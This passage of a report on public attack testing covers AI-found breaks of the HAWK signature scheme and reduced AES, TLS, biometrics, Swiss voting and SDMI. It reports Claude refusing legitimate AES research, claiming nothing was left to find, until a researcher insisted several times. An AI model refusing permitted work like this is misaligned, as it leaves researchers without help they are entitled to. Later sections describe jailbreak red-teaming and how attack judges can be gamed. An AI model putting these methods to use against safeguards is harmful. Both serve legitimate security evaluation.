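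Anthropic's statement that this cuts HAWK's key strength in half is a little imprecise, since the exponent for HAWK-512 falls by 28 per cent. Even so, the attack now needs about four trillion times fewer operations, which is well below the number needed for an AES-128 key search. HAWK-512 is therefore broken in the sense that MAGENTA was, although nobody can carry out 2^108 operations.

HAWK-256 is small enough to attack in practice. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the researchers needed only a few hours on one server to recover keys that could sign for two public HAWK-256 challenge keys. It also says that a separate team independently attacked HAWK with another model, GPT-5.6, by a different mathematical route. If so, more than one company's AI could find the weakness.

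Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. Several copies of Mythos worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. Their supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised them on keeping track of ideas and choosing software.

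Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, so they had weeks to consider it before the public post. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result on NIST's mailing list within about five hours of the post, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post. The Hacker News (2026) adds that before withdrawing HAWK, the designers confirmed that the attack nearly halves the search. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now records the withdrawal, which leaves eight candidates.

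HAWK's designers could have doubled the key size, but the scheme would have lost much of its appeal. NIST had already published a standard based on one lattice signature scheme, Dilithium, in August 2024 and was preparing another based on Falcon. According to the slides for its *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), a new lattice scheme would have to "significantly outperform" both or offer substantial extra security. Straznickas and Weis also identify number systems in which their attack fails, but a HAWK built on one of those would be a new design with no record of surviving attack. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted the designers' claim that HAWK provides a separate set of guarantees even when an attacker registers a malicious public key.

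Breaking HAWK, like breaking SIKE, was a success for the process because it happened before anyone had to rely on the scheme. It is a less reassuring success, though, because two of the attack's three steps had already been published, and one of HAWK's designers had told a NIST conference what to look for. This information was available for most of a year before anyone used it to complete the attack.

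### Seven rounds of AES, again

Anthropic's second result is a faster attack, found by Mythos, on a version of AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds. Attacks of this type store a huge table of partial results and then look up guesses in it. One stage of the previous best attack had to try 256 values for each lookup. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after further savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures it.

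The attack remains useless in practice because the attacker needs 2^105 blocks of their own choosing encrypted under the victim's key, about two trillion times as much data as the attack on MAGENTA required. It also still reaches only seven rounds, the same number cryptographers had reached by the end of the AES competition. After a strong model had produced a billion tokens of output, the security margin was still three rounds. This is modest evidence in favour of AES, and it is better evidence than an absence of reports, because somebody made a serious attempt and described it.

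In its first runs, Claude declined to work on the problem, saying that people had studied AES too thoroughly for there to be anything left to find. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. When an AI attacker fails to break a design, it may therefore mean only that the model gave up early.

Other ciphers did worse. Anthropic reports a preliminary attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices that is part of an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^86 operations, while the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The security margin is usually measured by the share of rounds that have been attacked, which hasn't changed even though the attack has gone from impossible in practice to easy.

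### What cheap attackers change

Anthropic's account includes the price of successful attacks but not the number of failed attempts. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic test, though three of its authors work at Anthropic. The researchers collected 191 designs, mostly from four NIST competitions, and gave AI agents the source code and two hours for each. An agent had to submit a program that defeats the design. The researchers then ran the program against fresh secret keys, so nobody had to judge whether an argument was convincing.

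Forty-nine of the designs had known practical breaks. The five main models defeated between 65 and 86 per cent of these, with Claude Mythos 5 at the top. Performance has improved quickly, since the older Claude Haiku 4.5 defeated none and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only nine. Memory may account for some successes, because most of the attacks have been public for years. To check this, the researchers included AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some models broke it by a simpler method when they could collect plenty of data, but none rediscovered the published attack's main technique.

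The other 142 designs had no practical break that was fast enough for the first group. Between them the models defeated 14 of these at full strength, and the researchers sorted the results by cause:

| Cause | Designs |
|---|---|
| Genuine flaw in the design | 2 |
| Gap in the specification | 2 |
| Bug in the designers' sample code | 10 |

One of the two genuine flaws was in SpoC, a lightweight cipher that mishandles empty messages. Two models independently found that two queries are enough to recover its 128-bit key. The other was in KINDI, a post-quantum method whose designers left out a standard safeguard because they believed they had proved it unnecessary. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong and used the error to recover the secret key. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

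KINDI is one of the 20 designs that NIST rejected in 2019 while they were unbroken, and Bernstein still counted it as unbroken in 2023. LIMA, which has one of the two specification gaps, is also among the 20. Counting both as failures would raise the total for that group from two to four. This gives some support to one explanation of Bernstein's puzzle, that rejected designs looked safer because people had stopped attacking them.

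Cheap attackers could remove much of that bias. An effort like the one against HAWK, at $100,000 per design, would cost less than $1 million for all nine third-round candidates, and the price seems to be falling. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen practical results against weakened versions of Keccak and hash functions built from AES, including the solution to a public challenge that had been unsolved for fifteen years. The models cost under $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. An agency could require an attack of this kind on every submission before the first round and again before each cut, so that scrutiny no longer depended on which designs people found interesting.

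Limited access to models is an obstacle to testing. Fluri and colleagues could not run their tests on GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because of the models' safeguards, and they could use Mythos 5 only through collaborators at Anthropic. Liu and colleagues met similar refusals and argue for openly available models, so that designers and public evaluators have the same tools as attackers.

Checking the results will take more human time. Anyone can check the HAWK-256 attack by running it and seeing whether the key works. The attack on seven-round AES can't be run, so two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month checking a week of the model's work before they were convinced it was correct. Liu and colleagues found that models that only reason about an attack, without running it, often miscount or skip conditions in ways that are hard to spot, so they have their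 agents break a weakened version in practice before extending the theory to stronger ones. This works well when the smaller version behaves like the full design. Even a working attack can be misleading, as the ten sample-code bugs show, because a person still has to decide whether it defeats the design or only one piece of software.

More time also helped the models. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it defeated 47 of the 49 designs with known breaks, up from 42. It also defeated at least one version, usually a weakened one, of 75 of the other 142 designs, up from 61. In most of the new successes, the model had already found the weakness in the shorter run but had run out of time to exploit it. A design that survives two hours of automated attack may therefore have a flaw that the attacker has already found.

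A clean record from before 2026 is therefore less valuable. In two rounds of review, people found no practical way to recover HAWK's keys, and then a model found one in less than three days. Other candidates in those rounds had the same kind of review, so until someone attacks them with comparable tools, their survival is weaker evidence of security than it was in May.

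## Open attack in other standards: web encryption, biometrics, voting and watermarks

A cipher is small and does a single job, so it is unusually easy to review publicly. Most security products are larger, and some contain parts that learned their behaviour from data, as AI systems do. Outsiders have attacked these products too, under very different terms and with very different results for the standards behind them.

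### TLS: attacks after release

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most web traffic. With TLS, a browser checks that it has reached the right website, and the two agree on secret keys to encrypt everything that follows. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, took over the protocol from the company Netscape in the 1990s and released versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 between 1999 and 2008.

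van der Merwe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, describes the routine in those years as design, release, break, patch. The patches were often narrow. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could work out a connection's secret by sending a server many altered messages and noting which ones produced a particular error. A sturdier way of formatting the secret was available when the IETF wrote versions 1.1 and 1.2. It kept the old format so that new software could talk to old, and told programmers to hide the error. Researchers then found other signs that gave away the same information, and one variant of the attack still worked in 2016.

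In TLS 1.1, the IETF's working group knowingly left a small timing difference that it thought nobody could exploit. Two researchers exploited it in 2013, and fixing it took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Phillip Rogaway pointed out another weakness in 1995, but the group still included it in TLS 1.0 in 1999 and didn't remove it until 2006. Much of the web still ran version 1.0 in 2011, so two hackers were able to use the weakness that year to steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

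Van der Merwe concludes that the TLS community seemed to need a working attack before it would deal with a known weakness. NIST was much stricter with the AES candidates, and counted an attack against MAGENTA even though nobody could have carried it out. The TLS community's approach also gave researchers an incentive to break protocols that people already relied on, because that earned them the most credit. Users then stayed exposed while software companies caught up. In February 2018, about 90 per cent of the sites in one large survey still supported TLS 1.0.

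### TLS 1.3: attacks on the drafts

The working group started drafting TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014 and asked academics to look for weaknesses before the protocol's release. Researchers analysed many of the successive drafts, and in February 2016 they met the engineers at a workshop called "TLS Ready or Not?". The group also made the protocol easier to analyse by separating the step that agrees on keys from the step that encrypts data. In older versions the two steps shared some keys, which made it hard to prove anything about either one alone.

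One of the analyses found a serious flaw. In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modeled draft 10 in Tamarin, a program that helps researchers prove that no sequence of messages violates a stated security property, or find one that does. Draft 10 passed, but when the researchers added a feature the working group was planning, which would let a server ask users to prove their identity partway through a connection, they found that an attacker could impersonate a user.

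Suppose Alice connects to a site run by Charlie, who is dishonest, while Charlie connects to Bob's bank. Charlie shares a key with Alice from an earlier visit and a different key with Bob. When both connections resume, Charlie copies the random numbers from each conversation into the other, so the two match except for their closing check messages, which depend on the keys. Charlie then asks for something only a customer may have, and Bob demands a signature. Charlie passes the demand to Alice, who signs a fingerprint of her conversation with Charlie. The fingerprint left out the check messages, so it was the same for both conversations, and Bob would have accepted Alice's signature and treated Charlie as Alice.

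In draft 11 the signature also covers the check messages, so the trick no longer works. Somebody had already suggested this change, but the group hadn't known that security depended on it.

Another team analysed draft 10 at about the same time and found it secure. Van der Merwe, who worked on the Tamarin analysis, presumes that they missed the flaw because the new feature wasn't yet officially in the draft. So the discovery depended on researchers asking what the engineers meant to add next. Like the proof for DFC in the AES competition, the other team's result applied only to what it had analysed.

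A definition of security can also be stricter than users need. In a paper in *Security Standardisation Research* (Chen, McGrew and Mitchell, 2016), Hideki Sakurada and three colleagues checked QUIC, a faster protocol that Google had built, by computer against a published definition of security. They found three attacks, which meant that an earlier proof was wrong. But they concluded that the attacks had no practical effect, because the definition was too strict, and they proposed relaxing it.

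In the same volume, Kenneth Paterson and van der Merwe compare TLS 1.3 with NIST's competitions. The IETF pooled ideas from everyone instead of choosing one complete protocol from those of rival teams. This approach may suit a protocol too large for one team to design, but the design kept changing, so some analyses were out of date within months. The group didn't realise that it lacked a full list of requirements until after the 2016 workshop, almost two years into the work. It also wanted to publish within a few months of the final draft, which left little time to study the version that people would use. For SHA-3, NIST announced its criteria in advance and ran the competition for five years. Paterson and van der Merwe think a competition might have worked for TLS as well, but doubt that it would have been as quick as the IETF's process.

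The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) replaced the specification in July but kept the version number, so eight years of use have not forced the group to design a successor. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the early analysis was the reason, because the group also removed many old, fragile features.

Analysis before release has since become routine. According to the IETF slides *TLS FATT*, a standing Formal Analysis Triage Team now assigns one of its members to each proposed change. The team's membership is public but it deliberates in private, and the working group makes the decision. In a proposal on the IETF site, one contributor calls this a historic change but warns that few people can do such analysis, the tools are hard to learn, and nobody has settled which parts of the work a draft's authors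 should do.

### Biometrics: a standard for measuring spoof detection

The TLS group could fix its flaw by changing what a signature covers. Engineers can't repair a trained model so neatly, which makes biometrics the closest of these precedents to AI security. A phone that unlocks with a face has to recognise its owner and also detect when someone is holding up a photograph of the owner. The detector is usually a classifier trained on real and fake faces. Similar detectors exist for gelatine fingerprints, printed irises and synthetic voices.

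The international standard for this is ISO/IEC 30107, whose first parts appeared in 2016 and 2017. Part 3 is a test-method standard and sets no pass mark, so buyers and certification schemes choose their own limits. It defines two main error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. Testers calculate it separately for each kind of spoof.
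- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the detector rejects as attacks.

Take an invented test of a face-operated door lock:

| What testers presented | Attempts | Detector's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 200 | 2 accepted | APCER 1% |
| Videos on a tablet | 200 | 6 accepted | APCER 3% |
| Silicone masks | 50 | 15 accepted | APCER 30% |
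| Genuine users | 1,000 | 40 rejected | BPCER 4% |

The lock accepted 23 of the 450 attacks, or about 5 per cent. That average understates the risk, because a burglar who knows about the masks will use one and get in 30 per cent of the time. The rate for the most successful kind of spoof is therefore a better measure of the lock's security. The manufacturer could make the detector stricter, but it would then reject more genuine users, and a lock that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero. The APCER and the rate of rejected genuine users are therefore meaningful only when a tester reports them together, at the same setting.

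Even if a detector stops all 150 masks in a test, its true rate of accepting masks could still be as high as 2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That bound applies only to masks like the ones the tester made.

Research groups have run public contests in spoof detection since 2009, when the universities of Cagliari and Clarkson held the first LivDet, for fingerprints. An iris version followed in 2013, and ASVspoof began testing detectors of fake speech in 2015. Entrants typically submit detectors or the scores their detectors produce, and the organisers supply the attacks. Unlike the AES designers, the entrants don't attack each other's work.

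The organisers often hold back some kinds of spoof so that entrants can't train on them. The ASVspoof 2015 test included five methods of faking speech that entrants had seen and five they hadn't. Detectors were compared by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector accepts fake speech and rejects genuine speech at the same rate. The winner's rate was about 0.4 per cent on the familiar methods and 2 per cent on the others. Nearly all the difference came from one unseen method, which joined up snippets of recorded speech and on which the winner's rate was about 8.5 per cent.

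Later results were worse. The organisers of the 2020 iris contest added attacks such as artificial eyes and the eyes of dead people, and offered no official training set. The best entry accepted a weighted average of 59 per cent of attacks across five kinds. It rejected fewer than 1 in 200 genuine eyes, so a stricter setting would have stopped more attacks, but a security buyer could hardly have used it as it was. The best equal error rate in the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021 was nearly 16 per cent, on test audio that came partly from unfamiliar sources and had been compressed in various ways.

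Even these contests were fairly mild tests, because nobody designed the attacks against a particular entry. ASVspoof 5, in 2024, came closer to a real attack, because contributors tested their fake speech on stand-in detectors and turned some of it into adversarial examples.

LivDet's organisers first used their own names for the two error rates and later adopted ISO's. It is unclear whether any contest result changed the ISO standard's text. But the contests do support the rule of reporting each kind of spoof separately, since an average would have hidden the snippet method in 2015.

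Testers using ISO/IEC 30107 can add a new spoof to their collection and measure it by the same formula, even if it fools every detector on the market. Such a spoof therefore doesn't invalidate the standard the way a fast attack invalidates a cipher. But because testers measure only the spoofs they have collected, a good score is weak evidence that a detector will catch spoofs nobody has tried. A test-method standard for AI would probably share this weakness.

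### Swiss Post: a prize for break-ins and a flaw in the code

Swiss Post invited the public to attack its new internet voting system, developed by the Spanish company Scytl, between 25 February and 24 March 2019. It offered up to 50,000 Swiss francs for changing votes without detection. The rules excluded attacks on voters' own computers and attempts to trick staff or overwhelm the servers with traffic. More than 3,000 people registered, and they sent in 173 reports. Swiss Post confirmed 16 of these, all minor, and nobody managed to alter a vote.

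The important discoveries came from people who read the source code. Swiss Post had released it separately in February, to anyone who registered and accepted conditions on how and when to publish findings. A copy soon leaked. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the code without accepting those conditions, and on 12 March they announced that an insider could replace votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was honest. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same flaw independently.

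Before decrypting the votes, the system shuffles them so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. It then has to prove that the shuffle neither added nor changed any. The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: a computer commits to a number now and reveals it later, and must not be able to change it in between. To commit to a number m, the computer picks a random number r and publishes

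C = g^m × h^r,

where g and h are fixed public values. This is secure as long as nobody knows how g and h are related. Suppose that an insider knows a number x such that h = g^x. Then C = g^(m + xr), and the insider can claim that the envelope held any other number m′ by revealing

r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

in place of r. The exponents add up to the same total, because m′ + xr′ = m + xr, so the check passes. The Swiss system did nothing to show that g and h had been chosen without anyone learning x. It is the mistake that NIST made with P and Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, in a different setting.

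Swiss Post answered that an attacker would need control of its secure computers and the help of several insiders. That was true, but the proof was meant to catch dishonest insiders. Later in March the same three researchers reported another flaw, this time in the proof of correct decryption. It could let a cheating authority turn valid votes into nonsense and still pass the check.

Several cantons were already using an older version of Swiss Post's system, which turned out to have a related flaw. By the end of March Swiss Post had withdrawn that version from the national vote in May, and in July it abandoned it permanently. The federal government then rewrote its rules so that cantons could use only systems with published code and continuing public scrutiny. Trials resumed in June 2023 with a redesigned system. Public attack improved both the rules and the software, though this took four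 years and the prize contest contributed little.

### SDMI: a challenge with the design withheld

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of companies that wanted music players to reject pirated songs. Its plan relied on watermarks, small changes to the sound that listeners can't hear but a device can detect. People who shared songs online usually compressed them first, so a player would reject a song that carried a watermark but showed signs of compression.

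On 15 September 2000 SDMI challenged the public to defeat six of its technologies by 8 October. Four were watermarks. For each watermark, entrants received a song with and without the mark, plus another marked song from which they had to remove it. An automatic checker on SDMI's website told them whether they had succeeded. SDMI didn't explain how the watermarks worked or let anyone examine the software that added or detected them. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, notes that in all six cases a real pirate would have had more information than the contestants.

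The terms also restricted entrants, who had to agree to use the music files only during the three weeks. Successful entrants could share a small cash payment if they signed away the right to discuss their findings. The team, which included Edward Felten of Princeton, later one of NIST's outside experts, gave up the money so that it could publish.

The team defeated all four watermarks, according to SDMI's own checker. Some of the marks were simple. One consisted of short bursts of sound around a single pitch, and shifting the whole song's pitch by about a quarter of a tone hid them. Another disappeared when the team stretched and squeezed the music by less than a thousandth of a second. The most elaborate mark used faint echoes whose timing changed every fiftieth of a second. The team removed it before understanding how it worked, by comparing the two versions of the first song and reversing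 the difference in the other song. When the team later worked out the echoes, it searched for patents and found one that described a very similar scheme, so keeping the method secret had protected very little.

The two remaining technologies were meant to stop people from compiling their own CDs, and the contest hardly tested them. SDMI's checker for one returned "invalid" for every submission, including samples SDMI had supplied as correct. Craver and colleagues reported the fault, but SDMI never repaired it. The team still found that the code meant to identify a genuine CD seemed to contain only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a collector with a little over 300 discs would probably own two with the same code. SDMI supplied no music for the other technology, so the team didn't attempt it. If nobody had broken either technology, that would have been almost no evidence that they were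 secure.

SDMI had also defined success too narrowly. Contestants had to remove the watermark, but a pirate might instead repair the part of it that compression damages, so that a copied song looked untouched, and the checker did not count this as a success. Entries also had to sound as good as the original, which the two sides could argue about. SDMI's trained listeners approved the team's attacks on one watermark, but the sound quality of its attacks on the others remained in dispute. The team was confident that it could have improved those attacks with more music to work on.

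Felten's team planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that on 9 April SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, warned the researchers in a letter that disclosure would go beyond what the agreement allowed and could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law against getting round copy protection. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a statement to the workshop on 26 April, Felten (2001) announced that the team would not give its talk, although the reviewers had enthusiastically recommended the paper. By then several websites had published the letter, and at least one had published the whole paper.

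The team finally presented its work that August at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory because he expected the organisations that had tried to stop the paper to keep trying. SDMI had stopped work in May without agreeing on a screening technology. The breaks can't have helped, but its members had other disagreements, so it is hard to say how much the breaks mattered.

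### Why only some attacks led to a better standard

Outsiders found flaws in all four cases, and the results differed mainly because of what the owners had to do next. The engineers who received the attack on TLS 1.3 were already writing the next draft and wanted to know what was wrong with it. Swiss Post was less welcoming, but its system had to provide proofs that outsiders could check, so a broken proof meant the system didn't meet the requirement. SDMI's members had made no public commitment to drop or repair a technology that failed, and their lawyer treated publication as the problem.

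Access to the design also helped attackers find flaws, though they didn't always need it. Felten's team defeated four secret watermarks in three weeks, so secrecy doesn't protect a weak design. But thousands of people attacked the Swiss voting site from outside and found nothing serious, while a handful of researchers with the code found a fatal flaw in about a month. If those researchers hadn't had the code, Swiss Post could have presented the intrusion test as a success.

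The prizes seem to have done little good. In both contests that offered money, the researchers who made the most important discoveries declined the organisers' terms so they could publish freely, and Felten's team received a legal threat anyway. AI researchers who test commercial models therefore have good reason to want legal protection before they start.

Biometrics had no dramatic break or lawsuit. Its standard survived every contest because it specifies only how to measure a detector's performance. The attacks tested the detectors themselves, which often missed spoofs that their designers hadn't seen.

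## What counts as breaking an AI system

The researchers who broke HAWK-256 recovered keys that anyone could check. But when someone gets a chatbot to say something it shouldn't, people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful, whether the chatbot would do it again, and whether the developer ever claimed that it wouldn't. An open competition for AI defences would need rules that settle these disputes in advance.

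### A security claim as a game

Cryptographers write a security claim as a game between an attacker and a referee. For digital signatures it goes like this:

1. The referee generates a secret key and the matching public key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker may ask for signatures on any messages they like, up to a fixed number.
3. The attacker hands in a message with a signature. They win if the signature passes the public check and they never asked for a signature on that message.

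The designers then claim that nobody has more than a negligible chance of winning for less than a stated cost, such as 2^143 operations.

Each part of the game prevents a dispute. A program decides who has won, so nobody has to judge whether a forgery is good enough. The second step fixes what the attacker may do, and the last condition stops the attacker from winning by returning a signature the referee supplied. Because the claim specifies the resources an attack would need, an attack that needs fewer can refute it on paper even if nobody has enough to run it, as happened to MAGENTA, though people then have to check the mathematics.

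A security game covers only what it describes. Timing leaks in Rijndael software, for example, were outside the game cryptographers had in mind when they judged the cipher.

### Where AI claims differ

Suppose a developer claims its assistant won't help anyone commit a crime. The attacker's options are easy to describe, since a user can type anything. A successful attack is much harder to define, because "help" and "crime" are everyday words, and no program can reliably check whether they apply.

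The closest AI counterpart to the cryptographic game may be the "probabilistic threat model" in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It specifies which responses count as a success for the attacker, the distribution of harmful requests from which testers draw their sample, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The attack success rate that testers report then estimates a probability, much as a drug trial estimates how a treatment would work in patients outside the trial.

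Testers can't apply the true criterion directly, so they use a judge, which may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another language model. A judge can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

Language models are popular judges because they are cheap, but they are least reliable on unfamiliar attacks and models, which a competition would most need them to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared their verdicts with human labels and found that judges that had done well on ordinary harmful text became unreliable when the attack or the model under attack changed. Attacks can distort a model's writing, and each model has its own style, so the judge has to classify text unlike any its developers tested it on. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting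 Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that a defender could also exploit the judge by running it inside the defence and blocking whatever it flags. The defence would then always get a perfect score, however many harmful answers the judge missed.

A cipher gives the same output every time for the same key and message, but a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so an attack that fails now may work on the next try. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The average success rate for a single try barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests were spread over a much wider range of values. Repeated attempts can therefore succeed far more often against one system than against another with the same average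 single-try rate.

There is also no accepted unit for the effort an attack takes. Testers count attempts, words, dollars or hours of expert time, and these don't convert into one another. If one person breaks a model in an afternoon with a clever story and a program breaks another model after 100,000 automated attempts, nobody can say which model was harder to break. Some attackers can also retrain a model whose internals are public, which takes different resources again.

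Researchers have tried three ways of organising refutation despite these problems.

### One failure ends the claim: birds and bicycles

The strictest rules came from a contest that Google researchers announced on 13 September 2018. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) invited people to submit image classifiers that never make a confident mistake, and others to fool those classifiers with any image. Earlier contests had allowed only small changes to existing photographs.

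An attacker could submit any picture, so somebody had to decide what it showed. The organisers therefore chose about the easiest question they could find, whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules. At least three people would look at each attacking image. It counted only if all of them were certain that it showed a bird or a bicycle but not both, and that the object was real, complete, unobstructed and at least half the size of the picture.

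The classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain if an image looked suspicious, which made the defender's task easier. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the organisers required 80 per cent accuracy on a private set of ordinary pictures, so a classifier could abstain on up to a fifth of them if it got the rest right.

Attackers had white-box access, including the trained model and its training code. A defence was broken if it gave a confident wrong answer on a single valid image. The organisers planned to publish the attacks every week, and a new defence could enter only if it withstood all the earlier ones. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers had offered a prize for breaking it, and the other half to attackers. Defenders could appeal if they thought an image was ambiguous. Before paying the main prize, a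 review board would re-examine every image the labellers had rejected, checking for valid attacks.

These rules are close to those of a cryptographic game, but they use the unanimous verdict of three people where the game would use a program. Getting that verdict is slow and costs money, so each team could submit only ten attacks a day. The method works because people rarely disagree about birds and bicycles. Three people would often disagree about whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, so a rule that discards every disputed case would discard many real failures.

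The organisers held a warm-up first, in which defenders faced three fixed attacks. Two of these altered pixels slightly and the third rotated and shifted the picture. The public scoreboard of the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge shows how accurate the models were on the four-fifths of images that they were most confident about:

| Model | Date | Rotation and shifting | First pixel attack | Second pixel attack |
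|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with no defence | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score on the warm-up attacks is weak evidence of security, as the organisers had warned. Brown and colleagues wrote a sham defence that added a little random noise to each picture and hid how confident the classifier was. The noise defeated one of the pixel attacks and hiding the confidence defeated the other, but neither made the classifier any better at recognising birds. An attacker who knew about these changes could have worked around them, but the warm-up used a fixed set of attacks.

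In April 2020 the organisers reported that they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's public page, and Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, both give 17 September 2020 as the date of the last code change. The full contest seems never to have opened, so nobody knows whether any classifier would have lasted 90 days. The organisers don't appear to have explained why it didn't open. People may have lost interest because the warm-up, which was meant as a rehearsal, took 15 months to produce an entry with full marks, or because many researchers were by then turning to language models, though this is a guess.

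### A bounded attacker and a measured score

Most research on adversarial examples avoided the need for human labellers by limiting how much the attacker could change an image. A common rule lets the attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes that small can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the original label still applies and a program can check whether the attack succeeded.

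Testers then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly whatever permitted changes the attacker makes. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 images correctly, and an attacker finds permitted changes that make it mislabel 40 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 50 per cent, and may be lower because the attacker can't try every possible change. If the designers claimed 50 per cent and a later attack lowers the figure to 10 per cent, the claim is refuted, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered images.

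This is a good rule for refuting a narrow claim. But real attackers don't respect the limit, and a classifier that resists tiny pixel changes may still fail when someone tilts the picture. Brown and colleagues estimated how little of the space of possible images such a rule covers. They let each of 229 × 229 pixels move up to 16 steps up or down, which allows about 32 of its 256 possible values. The share of images within reach of one test picture is then (32/256)^52,441, and even with 40,152 test pictures the total is about 1 in 10^47,000. (The paper prints 1 in 10^4,494, which appears to be a mistake.) The comparison exaggerates the problem because nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, but photographs taken from a new angle are also outside the limit.

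Rando and colleagues therefore call resistance to bounded changes necessary but not sufficient for security. They report that even this limited problem remains largely unsolved after about a decade of work.

Text has no comparable limit, because adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. More fundamentally, whether an image classifier is wrong depends on the picture it was shown, but a language model's developer wants some outputs never to appear, whatever the user types, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to.

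### A statistical case against a published claim

The third method is to test whether the system fails more often than its developer says, since some failures are expected. The AI Village, a volunteer group, tried this in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens out harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the organisers' side. Over two days, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports, and the judges paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

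A report had to show that the system violated its model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performs. This gave the judges a standard for assessing failures. AI Village wrote in its announcement that participants were looking for flaws "according to the model card", not according to a universal definition of a vulnerability. If the judges rejected a report, its author could appeal to independent experts.

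Some of the claims on the card were rates, such as the claim that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single answer to such a question doesn't refute this claim, which allows for 5 in every 100. If the model answered exactly 5 per cent of such questions, a tester who asked 100 would still get 8 or more answers about 13 per cent of the time. The tester would get 12 or more only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so 12 answers would be strong evidence against the claim.

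Many hackers were frustrated at first that a single example did not count, since in ordinary software one working attack is enough. In AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the judges explained that if a system behaves properly 99 per cent of the time, anyone can expect to find a failure within about 100 tries. They raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 prize for single examples. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying the $50 prize for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges initially rejected his single examples, and again when they ended the small prize for jailbreaks, but he went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would have kept going without the early $50 payments.

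Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) won the award for the best single submission. He explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that he had the model summarise laws that didn't exist. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each worked, and the judges asked for twenty. The organisers then added a warning about professional advice to the model card. They weren't entirely surprised, because the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document that participants hadn't seen.

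The event showed that volunteers can learn to make a statistical case in a weekend. It also exposed several weaknesses in the method, the most serious being that it can be unclear which questions the refusal rate applies to. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a model card needs correcting if the model refuses only 90 per cent of toxic questions about left-handed people. The card's claim of 95 per cent could be true of the developer's set of questions but false of the attacker's, and unless the card specifies the set, neither the developer nor the attacker is wrong.

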